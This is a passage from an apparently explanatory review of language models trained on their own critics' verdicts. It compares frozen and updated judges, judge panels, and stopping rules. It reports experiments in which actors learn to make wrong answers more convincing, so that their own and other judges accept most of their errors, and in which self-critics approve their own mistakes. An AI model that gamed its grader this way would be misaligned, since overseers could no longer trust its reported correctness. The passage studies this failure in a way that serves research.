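| Qwen3-4B, the self-judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
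| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

All the judges became easier to fool, including a larger one and two from other model families. The last row shows a panel that accepts an answer only when all three families agree, and it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The table shows the seed with the mildest result. Over three seeds, the panel accepted an average of 65 per cent of wrong answers.

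A panel that must be unanimous is much stricter than its members only if they accept different mistakes. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5 per cent (0.5³) of the wrong answers. But all three accept 73 per cent (0.9³) of the plausible ones and almost none of the rest, so the panel accepts about 36 per cent overall. If the actor makes all its wrong answers look plausible, the panel accepts 73 per cent of them.

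Zhou proves a general version of this. If each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer rises with one shared measure of plausibility, and the judges are otherwise independent, then making wrong answers more plausible cannot make the panel less likely to accept them. This holds for any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection, including majority and unanimous votes.

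Real judges do not share a single measure of plausibility, and their mistakes overlapped only partly. After training, all three families accepted the same 581 wrong answers, where about 497 would be expected if their verdicts were independent. On its own, Llama accepted 56.8 per cent of the wrong answers, and adding two more judges lowered that rate by less than two points.

Training against the panel did not change accuracy, but it made wrong answers more likely to be accepted. When the reward required all three judges to accept, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41 to 73 per cent. A larger Qwen model that was not part of the reward also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56 to 85 per cent. With Llama as the only judge, a gap of about 40 points remained after training. These results fit the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw with their averaged panel.

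### How far the effect extends

With reasoning allowed, the Qwen actors began at 76 to 88 per cent accuracy and ended with gaps of about 9 to 13 points. Zhou concludes that the danger is greatest for actors that often answer wrongly. But the gaps were small mainly because the actors gave few wrong answers. In the 4-billion-parameter run, a single-seed audit, the judge still accepted 54 per cent of wrong answers after training.

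High accuracy early in training doesn't guarantee that the gap will stay small either. Rentschler and Roberts's actor passed 90 per cent accuracy, where the gap could be at most 10 points, but its accuracy fell with longer training, which made a larger gap possible. Zhou's high-accuracy runs were probably too short to show such a decline.

The effect also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B, used as both actor and judge, showed a weaker version, probably because it started as a strict judge, accepting only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers. With Gemma-3-12B in both roles, three of five seeds showed the inflation, with the judge's false-positive rate rising from 54 per cent to between 75 and 82 per cent and no significant change in accuracy. The other two seeds showed no significant rise in acceptance. Answers also grew longer in the three affected runs, whereas Qwen's accepted mistakes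 had grown shorter, so length alone would be an unreliable warning sign.

Zhou found a similar gap in programming without training the actor or limiting its reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems and then judged them, while hidden tests determined which worked. With one program per problem, the acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the true success rate. When the judge could choose from all 16, it accepted about 88 per cent of its choices, but only 29 per cent of its choices worked, compared with 27 per cent for a single program. This is the selection effect from the previous section, and a yes-or-no judge makes it worse because it cannot rank the programs it accepts. On a hard problem, it nearly always accepts at least one of the 16 attempts, even if none of them works.

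The judge's instructions also mattered. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B accepted too few of these programs, and the gap with 16 candidates was −11 points. With a more lenient prompt, the gap on the same programs was +72 points.

### A judge that answers first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the actor's answer if it was unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of the trained actor's wrong answers. In another version, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the actor's, and to accept only if the two matched. It then accepted 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, even though it could see the actor's answer from the start.

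Both figures come from the 128-question audit, which contained roughly 90 wrong answers, so 1.2 per cent of them is about one answer. The result was almost the same on all 1,319 problems, where a judge that solved each problem without seeing the actor's answer accepted about 1 per cent of the wrong answers and 97 per cent of the right ones.

The false-positive rate was low because a judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate is at most its error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of them, which gives a limit of 7 per cent, and the actual rate was lower because two wrong answers often differ. The judge that had only been told to solve the problem first had a false-positive rate far above this limit. If it followed its instructions at all, the answer in front of it must have influenced its solution.

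However, this judge had an advantage that would often be missing in practice. The actor was right only 20 per cent of the time because it could not reason at length, while the same model solved 93 per cent of the problems when it judged. Comparing the actor's answers with the judge's was therefore close to using an answer key that is 93 per cent correct. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved the problem could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write at most 256, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computation.

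If the actor and the judge are the same model and are allowed the same amount of reasoning, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer to a question in 60 per cent of its attempts. A judge that first solves the question itself will accept that answer about 60 per cent of the time. On average, each answer's reward would be the probability that the model gives it, so training would make the model's most common answer even more common, much as a majority vote favours that answer.

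In the programming test, the effect of answering first also depended on the judge's skill. It made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, widening the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than that.

Zhou also trained actors on the verdict of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the actor's answer. In audits of three Qwen runs, this judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers, and with Gemma as the actor it accepted less than 1 per cent of them. The method prevented the score from inflating, but the actor's accuracy in mathematics remained about the same. It needs answers that can be matched, such as whole numbers, and Zhou leaves essays and other open-ended work for future research. The study is a preprint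 by a single author, and many of its audits used only 128 or 256 questions, so the exact rates need replication.

### Why the two experiments differ

The two studies differ in several ways, and neither tests every difference separately, so any explanation is partly interpretation. The most important difference is probably how much each actor could reason. Rentschler and Roberts told the actor to think step by step and allowed 512 tokens for each solution, so it could earn a higher score by solving more problems. Zhou's actor had largely lost this option. Even training on correct answers improved it by only 3 points, and making mistakes look better was an easier way to raise its score.

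This would also fit the late collapse in the first experiment. While many solutions are wrong, the actor can raise its score a lot by becoming more accurate. Once accuracy passes 90 per cent, further gains in accuracy can add little to the score, but more convincing wording can still raise the probability of "Yes". The same actor could therefore become more correct at first and only more convincing later.

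The starting models matter too. A base model still has to learn to follow instructions and present an answer, and a judge can easily reward both. Zhou's model had already been trained to do this, so it had less room to improve in these ways.

The updates also differed. Rentschler and Roberts sampled new solutions for each update and rewarded small differences in the judge's confidence. In Zhou's experiment, any score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance, and DPO trained on pairs collected at the start of each round. A question gave no training signal when the judge accepted all four answers. On the other questions, the accepted answer was usually wrong, going by the 28 per cent figure above. A graded score can keep information about quality that a yes-or-no verdict loses, but it would not remove a bias towards plausible mistakes.

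A clearer test would apply Zhou's hidden audit to a base model with room to reason. It would use the same questions for graded and yes-or-no rewards, and train long enough to see a collapse.

### How much of the early gain is format?

The rise from 30 to over 90 per cent may overstate how much better Rentschler and Roberts's actor became at mathematics. A solution counted as correct only if a program could find the right whole number inside a particular marker at the end. Suppose the base model could solve 85 per cent of the problems but used the required format only 35 per cent of the time. Its measured accuracy would be about 30 per cent, and learning only the format would raise it to 85 per cent.

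The judge could teach this format without checking the mathematics, because its instructions were to treat an answer as incorrect if the formatting made the answer impossible to find. Rentschler and Roberts compared the self-judge with correct answers but not with a reward for formatting alone, so we don't know how much of their gain came from formatting.

Experiments with meaningless rewards show why such a comparison matters. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect rewards, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Most of the gain also disappeared on 2025 competition problems, which were newer than the model.

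A random reward is unrelated to which answer is right, and its effects would cancel out on average if GRPO did not clip, or cap, changes in probability. This clipping is one explanation for the gain. If the cap allows an increase of at most a fifth, a word with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, while one with a probability of 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. The cap may therefore favour what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, this includes working through problems in the style of computer code, which often helps it.

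This explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found that clipping had too small an effect to matter and that models outside the Qwen family made similar gains. The explanation is also unlikely to account for the GSM8K result, because Rentschler and Roberts made only one pass over each batch and clipped an answer's weight only when its probability had grown about sixfold.

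Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during its earlier training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have leaked, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the model family used in both GSM8K experiments. Its tests did not cover GSM8K, so memorisation is only a possibility in those experiments.

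Format can also account for part of these gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the prompt template used in training lowered the base model's initial score. Much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template. An instruction-tuned version of the model gained very little, which fits this explanation.

Some papers dispute that memorisation is the main cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found none of its training datasets among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and attributes the effect of clipped random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's answers are. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that a model can be good at a kind of task without having seen the test. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), rewarding an answer's format and length improved results on three benchmarks that the study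 considered free of leaked problems. However, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats one of them, MinervaMath, as contaminated.

An experiment with an OLMo-2 model suggests that random rewards help only when the model's outputs contain something useful to reinforce. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random strings of tokens and trained the model with random rewards, either with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy differed sharply between the two versions. The instruction can prompt the model to produce mathematical reasoning, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

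These results make a self-judge's early gain hard to interpret without a control. If a random or format-only reward produces nearly the same improvement, the judge's scores contributed little. These results don't explain the collapse, however, because learning the right format would not make a model start giving wrong answers with empty assurances.

### A self-judge for agents that use apps

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, included a random reward in their experiments on AppWorld. This is a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out requests, such as following every artist of a certain genre in the user's playlists. The judge writes a list of criteria for each task and checks the agent's record against it. If p is the number of criteria passed and f the number failed, the reward is

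(p − f) / (p + f)

For example, four passes and two failures give a reward of 2/6, or 0.33. The method also gives more credit to the steps that the judge links to passed criteria. AppWorld's own tests measured whether the agent had completed each task, but the judge-based training never used them.

All the actors started from Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives their success on the standard test tasks and the share of tasks they completed in all three attempts.

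| Source of the reward | Average success | Success in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 69.4% | 47.6% |
| AppWorld's tests | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 85.3% | 72.8% |
| The actor as its own judge | 81.1% | 65.5% |

The model trained on random rewards averaged 74.0 per cent success. The model trained on its own scores did clearly better, so its gain of almost 12 points probably didn't come only from the general effects of training. But the untrained model's results varied considerably between runs, so random rewards may not have helped at all.

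Training on its own verdicts made this actor better at its tasks by an independent measure. It also did slightly better than the actor trained on AppWorld's tests, but that actor did not have the step-by-step credit. On a harder set of tasks, the self-judged actor was less reliable, completing 36.9 per cent of them in all three attempts, while the actor trained on the tests completed 40.4 per cent.

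Gandhi and colleagues also had the self-judge, an earlier version of the actor, judge the records from the run that GPT-5.4 had judged, using the same criteria. Over 60,689 verdicts, the two agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 passed 72 per cent of the criteria, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with it that often. The self-judge passed 30.4 per cent of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed but failed only 1.3 per cent of those that GPT-5.4 had passed.

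This leniency grew from 22.1 per cent in the first quarter of training to 34.9 per cent in the last. GPT-5.4 supplied the rewards in this run, so the leniency cannot have come from an actor learning to produce what its own critic scores highly. The criteria also changed during training, and Gandhi and colleagues think the later ones required finer distinctions. GPT-5.4 is only another judge, so the comparison measures agreement between judges, not accuracy.

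Even so, the self-judge was much less lenient than Zhou's, which accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers before training. One likely reason is that the self-judge answered narrower questions. A judge can more easily check from the record whether an agent removed duplicates before following a list of artists than whether a whole solution is right. The record also contains the apps' responses, which give the judge information from outside the model.

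The final self-judging system had a further safeguard that the comparison left out. Its judge reasoned before each verdict and scored every record three times, and a criterion counted as met only if it passed all three times. A version without the reasoning or the repeated scoring averaged 79.3 per cent success, compared with 81.1 per cent for the final system.

Writing useful criteria was harder for the actor than applying them. When it merged proposed criteria into a final list, it kept 15.3 on average, while GPT-5.4 kept 6.3. Every attempt met many of the extra criteria, so those could not help separate good attempts from bad.

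### Self-scores in games

*S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared self-scores directly with environment rewards. Seven language models played seven text games and predicted the immediate reward for each of their own actions. The program recorded the true reward but did not show it to them. The comparison covered 116,117 actions. For four of the games, the table shows how often each model was right about whether an action earned a positive reward, and how often it made each kind of mistake.

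| Game | Agreement | Predicted a reward, got none | Predicted none, got a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49.6% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Trust Evolution | 66.5% | 29.1% | 4.4% |
| Minesweeper | 82.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88.1% | 3.2% | 8.7% |

The models were too optimistic in five of the seven games, but in Minesweeper and Plants vs. Zombies they more often missed a reward. Agreement was high in some games partly because many actions earned nothing, which is easy to predict. The models judged themselves least accurately where the result was hard to see from the action alone. In the chess task, a model had to work out the exact positions of many pieces, and an answer could look complete with several pieces in the wrong place. In Trust Evolution, the reward depended on an opponent's hidden strategy.

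Better judgment did not lead to faster improvement. The models carried their experience forward in the prompt, as a full record or a summary, and their weights did not change. Shi and colleagues measured how accurately each model had judged its actions between two tests, and how much its game score then changed. The correlation was practically zero (−0.01). Each test had only three games, so chance may have hidden a weak relationship. But a model can also judge a move correctly and still fail to draw a lesson that applies to the next game. In Minesweeper, for instance, a general rule to avoid risky squares does not identify which square is safe.

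Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its own experience. The training data kept actions that the model had scored highly and left out or corrected those it had scored low. In Trust Evolution, the model's score rose from 0 to as much as 30 and was above the starting level at 18 of 19 later checkpoints. The model did not improve in three other games and made only small or temporary gains in two. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round of training and stayed there. Wrong self-scores may have caused this drop. But the training games also had easier rules than the test games, and the model may have learned habits that only worked under those easier rules.

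## Should the critic stay fixed or learn along with the actor?

The critic can keep the weights it had before training, or its weights can change along with the actor's. A frozen critic applies the same standard throughout, so its scores can rise only if the actor's answers change. But as the actor keeps changing, a frozen critic can become less able to judge its answers.

A fixed critic may stop telling the actor's answers apart. Suppose a critic scores answers correctly up to a quality of 8 and gives anything better an 8 as well. Once the actor writes answers worth 8, 9, 9 and 10, all four score 8, so training no longer favours the best one and improvement stops. A fixed critic may also misjudge unfamiliar answers. Zhou's frozen judge, for example, accepted far more of the actor's wrong answers after a round of training.

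A critic that learns along with the actor can adapt to new answers, but its standard can drift. If the two share weights, an update that makes the model more likely to write an answer may also make it more likely to approve that answer. For instance, if a solution with a missing step earns a high score, the actor will write more such solutions, and the same update might lead the critic to accept the missing step. This mechanism is a hypothesis that none of the experiments below isolates. It is hard to confirm because, as Zhou's result shows, acceptance can rise even when the critic stays the same.

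A direct test would have the original model and the trained model judge the same wrong answers, some written by the trained model and some by an unrelated model. If the trained model accepted more answers from both sources than the original did, it would have become more lenient overall. If it accepted more of its own answers but not more of the unrelated model's, that would support the hypothesis. General leniency would do little harm where training subtracts the group's mean score, but leniency towards particular mistakes is more dangerous because it changes how the answers rank.

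Designers can also choose something in between by periodically copying the actor's current weights into the critic, at an interval they choose. The early self-judging methods differ in this choice.

### A self-judge that never changes

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, froze the judge because its rewards might otherwise shift as the model changed. The actor was FLAN-T5-Large, a language model with 780 million parameters, and the judge was a copy with the initial weights. For reasoning problems, the judge labelled each answer correct or incorrect, for a reward of 1 or 0. It rated translations and summaries from 1 to 10. They then trained the actor using PPO with a KL penalty for 6,000 steps on each task.

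Average accuracy on 12 reasoning tasks rose by 5.6 points with training. On one of them, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, accuracy rose from 43.6 to 52.9 per cent. Training on the correct answers instead raised it to 72.2 per cent, so the judge's scores gave only part of the possible improvement. The judge stayed fixed during the loop, and the reward used no labels. Pang and colleagues left open whether the initial model's judgement would remain good enough as the actor improved.

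### Updating the judge after every round

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that a frozen reward model limits how far the actor can improve. They therefore used Llama 2 70B as both actor and critic, so each round of training updated both.

The model got its initial standard from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, the researchers had a model assess answers that people had already ranked, and kept the assessments that agreed with the human order. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored every answer three times on a scale up to 5. DPO then trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest. Because the model was its own judge, the judge stayed fixed while scoring each round's answers and changed before the next round.

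The main experiment had two such rounds. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also became better at judging, measured against human rankings. The new rounds trained it only on pairs of answers, so this improvement was a side effect. Sharing weights therefore did not make the judge worse, at least over two rounds.

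The model did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and the researchers concluded that their training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. They also used an outside signal to help decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, Claude 2, another company's model, compared the latest answers with those from the previous checkpoint.

Results from longer runs were less encouraging. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) included a self-judging baseline on two models. With a Llama-3 model, the win rate rose from 20.3 per cent after the first round to 21.8 after the second, then fell to 16.9 after the third. With the other model, the win rate fell slightly in each round after the first. The judge did not necessarily cause these declines, because the study reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed.

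*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) extends the method to individual reasoning steps. It too begins with selected examples of judging, before the model chooses between its own steps.

### A judge of the judge

Self-Rewarding trains the judge only indirectly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains it directly by giving the same model a third role, the meta-judge, in which it picks the better of two judgments.

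In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to every prompt and judged each answer 11 times. The average scores determined which answers the actor learned to prefer. To train the judge, the researchers picked the answer to each prompt whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders because it might favour whichever came first. A rating system like the one used in chess turned these comparisons into a ranking, and DPO trained the model to prefer the best judgment to the worst.

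The researchers compared this method with Self-Rewarding, using the same starting model and answer-length control. The untrained model had a win rate of 22.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. Initial training on examples of judging, based on human rankings, raised it to 25.5 per cent. The table gives the later win rates.

| Round | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
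| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 4.0 |

Only the first two rounds trained the judge directly. The last two used only pairs of answers, yet the largest difference appeared after round 4. Improving the judge may have had a delayed benefit, but the uneven pattern makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to the meta-judge.

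The meta-judge is the same model as the judge, so it has no independent knowledge of which verdict is right. Both roles favored longer text. The researchers corrected this by adding a standard for length that the model's own judgments lacked. Among the answers with scores close to the highest, they chose the shortest as the preferred one, and they discarded pairs in which the preferred judgment was too long.

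### A direct comparison of fixed and moving judges

The methods above differ in too many ways to show what freezing the judge does. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, compared the two options within one method. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general questions, using either the original model or the current actor as the judge.

The judge wrote a note on what each answer lacked. A separate, fixed model turned the answer and the note into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and the score was the similarity between the two lists. If the judge found nothing missing, the score was 1, the maximum. An online version of DPO then trained the actor to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

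GPT-4o-mini compared 1,000 answers from each trained actor with answers from the untrained model. The controls were a judge that chose at random and one that gave an ordinary rating from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Random | 49.9% |
| Ordinary rating | 50.1% |
| Missing content, moving judge | 51.3% |
| Missing content, fixed judge | 52.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With 1,000 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone, more than twice the 0.7-point gap between the fixed and moving judges. Each actor would need about 40,000 independent comparisons for a gap this small to reach two standard errors. Rentschler and Roberts also found only a small difference between live and frozen judges.

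The fixed critic produced a larger fall in the training loss, 0.0059 compared with 0.0033. Stranges and Yang hypothesize that a critic that keeps learning gives the actor a changing target. But the loss measures how well the actor has learned the critic's preferences, so the larger fall may only mean that a fixed critic is easier to satisfy. The actor's outputs also became less varied with the fixed critic, and their entropy, a measure of randomness, fell about twice as much.

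### A frozen judge with limited influence

Freezing the critic does not guarantee stable training. In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images, on mathematics problems with diagrams. The critic was a frozen copy of the starting model. When its raw score was the only reward, training became unstable and the answers grew noticeably longer. The researchers attribute this to scores for different questions not being on the same scale, so a few high-scoring solutions can dominate the updates.

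In their own method, the judge only adjusts a reward for consistency. The actor writes eight solutions to each problem, and each solution's initial reward is the share of the eight that reach the same answer. The judge gives the solution a score s between 0 and 1 for correctness, reasoning and use of the image. The method turns this score into a multiplier:

g(s) = 1 + 0.2σ(s − 0.95) − 0.2σ(0.4 − s)

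Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The final reward is the initial reward times g(s), minus a penalty if the solution breaks the format rules.

With these settings, g is about 0.94 for the lowest possible score and 1.03 for the highest. Suppose four of the eight solutions give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. Even if the judge gives the wrong solutions 0 and the right ones 1, the wrong ones get 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47 and the right ones only 0.375 × 1.03 = 0.39. With eight solutions, the judge can never put a less common answer ahead of a more common one. It can still separate solutions whose answers are equally common, including all eight when they agree.

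This small influence still helped. The table gives the average accuracy on two benchmarks of visual mathematics.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, before training | 22.65% |
| Consistency alone | 22.85% |
| Judge's raw score alone | 24.20% |
| Majority vote alone | 24.45% |
| Consistency adjusted by the judge | 26.90% |
| The same, with a different calculation of advantages | 27.55% |

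The judge's raw score did raise accuracy, despite the unstable training, but by less than its adjustment of the consistency reward.

The full method could still reinforce mistakes, for example when most solutions shared a wrong answer and the judge also scored it highly. The chance that at least one of ten attempts was right fell from 57 to 54 per cent after training with the full method, and was 48 per cent after training on majority votes. The reward used neither correct answers nor an outside reward model, and the judge stayed fixed. Wu and colleagues leave open how to go beyond the judge's limits and how the system should decide when to update the judge.

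### Training the judge on pairs with an expected order

A critic trained on its own scores may repeat its mistakes. To avoid this, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained the critic in *J-Zero* on pairs of answers ranked without using its scores.

In J-Zero, a challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The solver is the actor, and its reward is the judge's score. The challenger gets a higher reward for varied, well-formed tasks on which the solver scores poorly. The challenger and solver start from the same language model, but the judge is a separate reward model with its own weights, so updating the solver cannot directly change how the judge scores answers, as it could if the solver judged its own.

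The judge learns from two kinds of pairs of answers. In the first, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the method labels the solver's answer as better because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the second, the solver answers a task both directly and in parts. The challenger divides the task, such as planning a family trip to Paris, into parts such as transport, hotels, daily activities and restaurants, then combines the solver's answers to them. The method labels the combined answer as better than the direct one.

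For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(J(better) − J(worse))

where J is the judge's score. If the two scores are equal, this loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the answer labelled better leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2.

The expected order is only an assumption, and early in training it was often wrong. Chu and colleagues had an independent model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. Excluding ties, its judgments matched 87.9 per cent of the solver–challenger labels in the first round but only 21.1 per cent of those for combined answers, probably because the solver could not yet answer the parts reliably. Training used equal numbers of both kinds, so only about 55 per cent of the labels in that round were right by this measure. Agreement on combined answers passed 50 per cent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 per cent, while agreement on the solver–challenger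 pairs fell to about 66 per cent.

The researchers repeated the training with a frozen judge to see whether updating the judge helped. The table gives average benchmark scores for Qwen3-4B-Base as the solver, with judges of 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Judge | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| 8 billion, frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
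| 8 billion, live | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 billion, frozen | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 billion, live | 52.6 | 22.3 |

The live judge did better in all four comparisons, most clearly on open-ended tasks, but a frozen judge still produced most of the improvement. With the larger judge, the gain on checkable tasks was 7.8 points when frozen and 9.5 when live, and on open-ended tasks it was 6.8 and 11.2. The choice of judge also mattered. On open-ended tasks, the smaller frozen judge beat the larger one by 3.2 points.

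With the larger frozen judge, the solver kept pace with the live-judge version for about three rounds and then stopped improving, while the live-judge version improved through the tenth. This timing fits Chu and colleagues' conclusion that the solver had reached the point where the frozen judge could no longer separate good answers from bad ones, as in the example of the judge that never scored above 8.

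Labelling the solver's answer as better than the challenger's in every pair might also bias the judge towards the solver's style. The second kind of pair works against this, because it labels the solver's direct answer as worse. On RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.61 to 93.95 per cent, which removed about 18 per cent of its errors. The judge also became harder to mislead with polished writing, as its accuracy on the hardest pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, rose from 85.1 to 89.9 per cent. On the easiest pairs, accuracy fell slightly, from 97.4 to 96.7 per cent.

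J-Zero describes its training as using "zero data", but the training still depends on outside information. The judge starts as a ready-made reward model already trained on preference data. The researchers also stopped each run when its average benchmark score began to fall and kept the checkpoint from just before the decline. The tenth-round result therefore does not show that the judge's own score would have been enough to decide when to stop. Gains were much smaller with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the challenger and solver, at 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

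### Removing the judge or giving it new evidence

G-Zero, another method from 2026, has no judge, so it avoids the choice between a frozen and a live one. Its challenger writes hints, which the method uses to build preference pairs from the solver's answers, and DPO trains the solver on these pairs. In experiments by Chu and colleagues, G-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to only 47.4 on checkable tasks and 10.9 on open-ended ones, and its results declined after the second round. They kept G-Zero's original training set-up, but they were comparing it with their own method.

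A critic can also receive new information without any change to its weights. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to propose improvements to other language models. Testing a proposal may require a full training run, and at ten GPU hours per run, testing tens of thousands of proposals would take hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They therefore have a frozen language model predict how much each proposal would help, and use that prediction as the reward.

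The critic makes these predictions using records of real experiments in its prompt. The records are an outside signal, although they describe earlier experiments and not the proposal under review. Developers could in principle add new results to the prompt as the actor's proposals change, though each result would require a real experiment. This would keep the critic's information current without training it on its own verdicts.

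## Is a satisfied critic a good reason to stop?

A closed loop has no outside signal to show when the work is finished, so designers often use the critic's output to decide when to stop. This rule can apply to three decisions. An actor that revises an answer can stop when the critic finds no more faults. An actor that writes one candidate after another can stop at the first one the critic accepts. Designers can also end a training run when the critic's score stops rising. A mistake about when to end training affects every answer the actor gives afterwards, rather than just one as in the first two cases.

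### How likely an accepted answer is to be right

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted answer is right:

P(right, given accepted) = at / (at + (1 − a)f)

Here a is the actor's accuracy, t is the share of right answers the critic accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The table applies the rule to 1,000 answers, using the rates Zhou measured before and after an actor trained on its own verdicts.

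| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 201 of 209 | 195 of 202 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 of 791 | 723 of 798 |
| All answers accepted | 716 | 918 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 28% | 21% |

The critic's rates after training come from one of three runs, so the total is slightly below the three-run average of 938.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, the critic's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. This ratio was 0.964/0.651, or 1.48, before training and 0.965/0.906, or 1.07, afterwards. The critic accepted answers more often, but its acceptance had become almost worthless as evidence. Even with the earlier ratio, the actor would need to be 86 per cent accurate before an accepted answer had a 90 per cent chance of being right. The ratio for the judge that solved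 each problem itself is about 81, so 96 per cent of the answers it accepted from the original actor would be right.

### Sampling until the critic accepts

Suppose the actor keeps writing new answers until the critic accepts one. At the rates from before training, each attempt has a 71.6 per cent chance of acceptance. The chance that the critic accepts at least one answer rises to 92 per cent with two attempts, 97.7 with three and 99.4 with four.

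If the attempts are independent, the accepted answer is still right only 28 per cent of the time, whether the critic accepts the first attempt or the fourth, because an earlier rejection does not change the next attempt. Retrying therefore makes it nearly certain that the critic will accept an answer, but does not make the accepted answer more likely to be right.

This holds for attempts at one question, or at questions of equal difficulty. When difficulty varies, retrying can make accepted answers less reliable on average. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and an actor gets 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones right on each attempt. The critic accepts 96 per cent of right answers and half of wrong ones. After one attempt per question, 66 per cent of accepted answers are right. If the actor retries until every question has an accepted answer,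 the figure falls to 56 per cent. This is because a single attempt leaves many hard questions without an accepted answer, and most of the answers that retrying adds for them are wrong. The critic still helps a little, because accuracy without it would be 50 per cent.

### Revising until no objections remain

The calculation changes when the actor reads the critic's comments, because the next draft then depends on them. The comments can make each draft better, but they can also lead the actor towards whatever the critic overrates.

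*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential version of this procedure. One language model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it. Its weights stay fixed, but its earlier drafts and comments remain in the prompt. The loop ends when the comments contain a signal to stop or after a set number of rounds, which was at most four in the experiments.

The method improved results on most of the seven tasks. In making programs faster, the average score across three models rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one revision, 27.9 after two and 28.8 after three. Some of the largest gains are harder to interpret. In dialogue, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent, but GPT-4 also judged which replies were better.

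In mathematics, where the researchers could check the answers, the models gained between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases, although only 74.8 per cent of its initial answers were right. If the 94 per cent refers to those initial answers, ChatGPT approved at least three-quarters of its wrong ones. The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. So the models could fix some of their mistakes, but they often stopped before trying.

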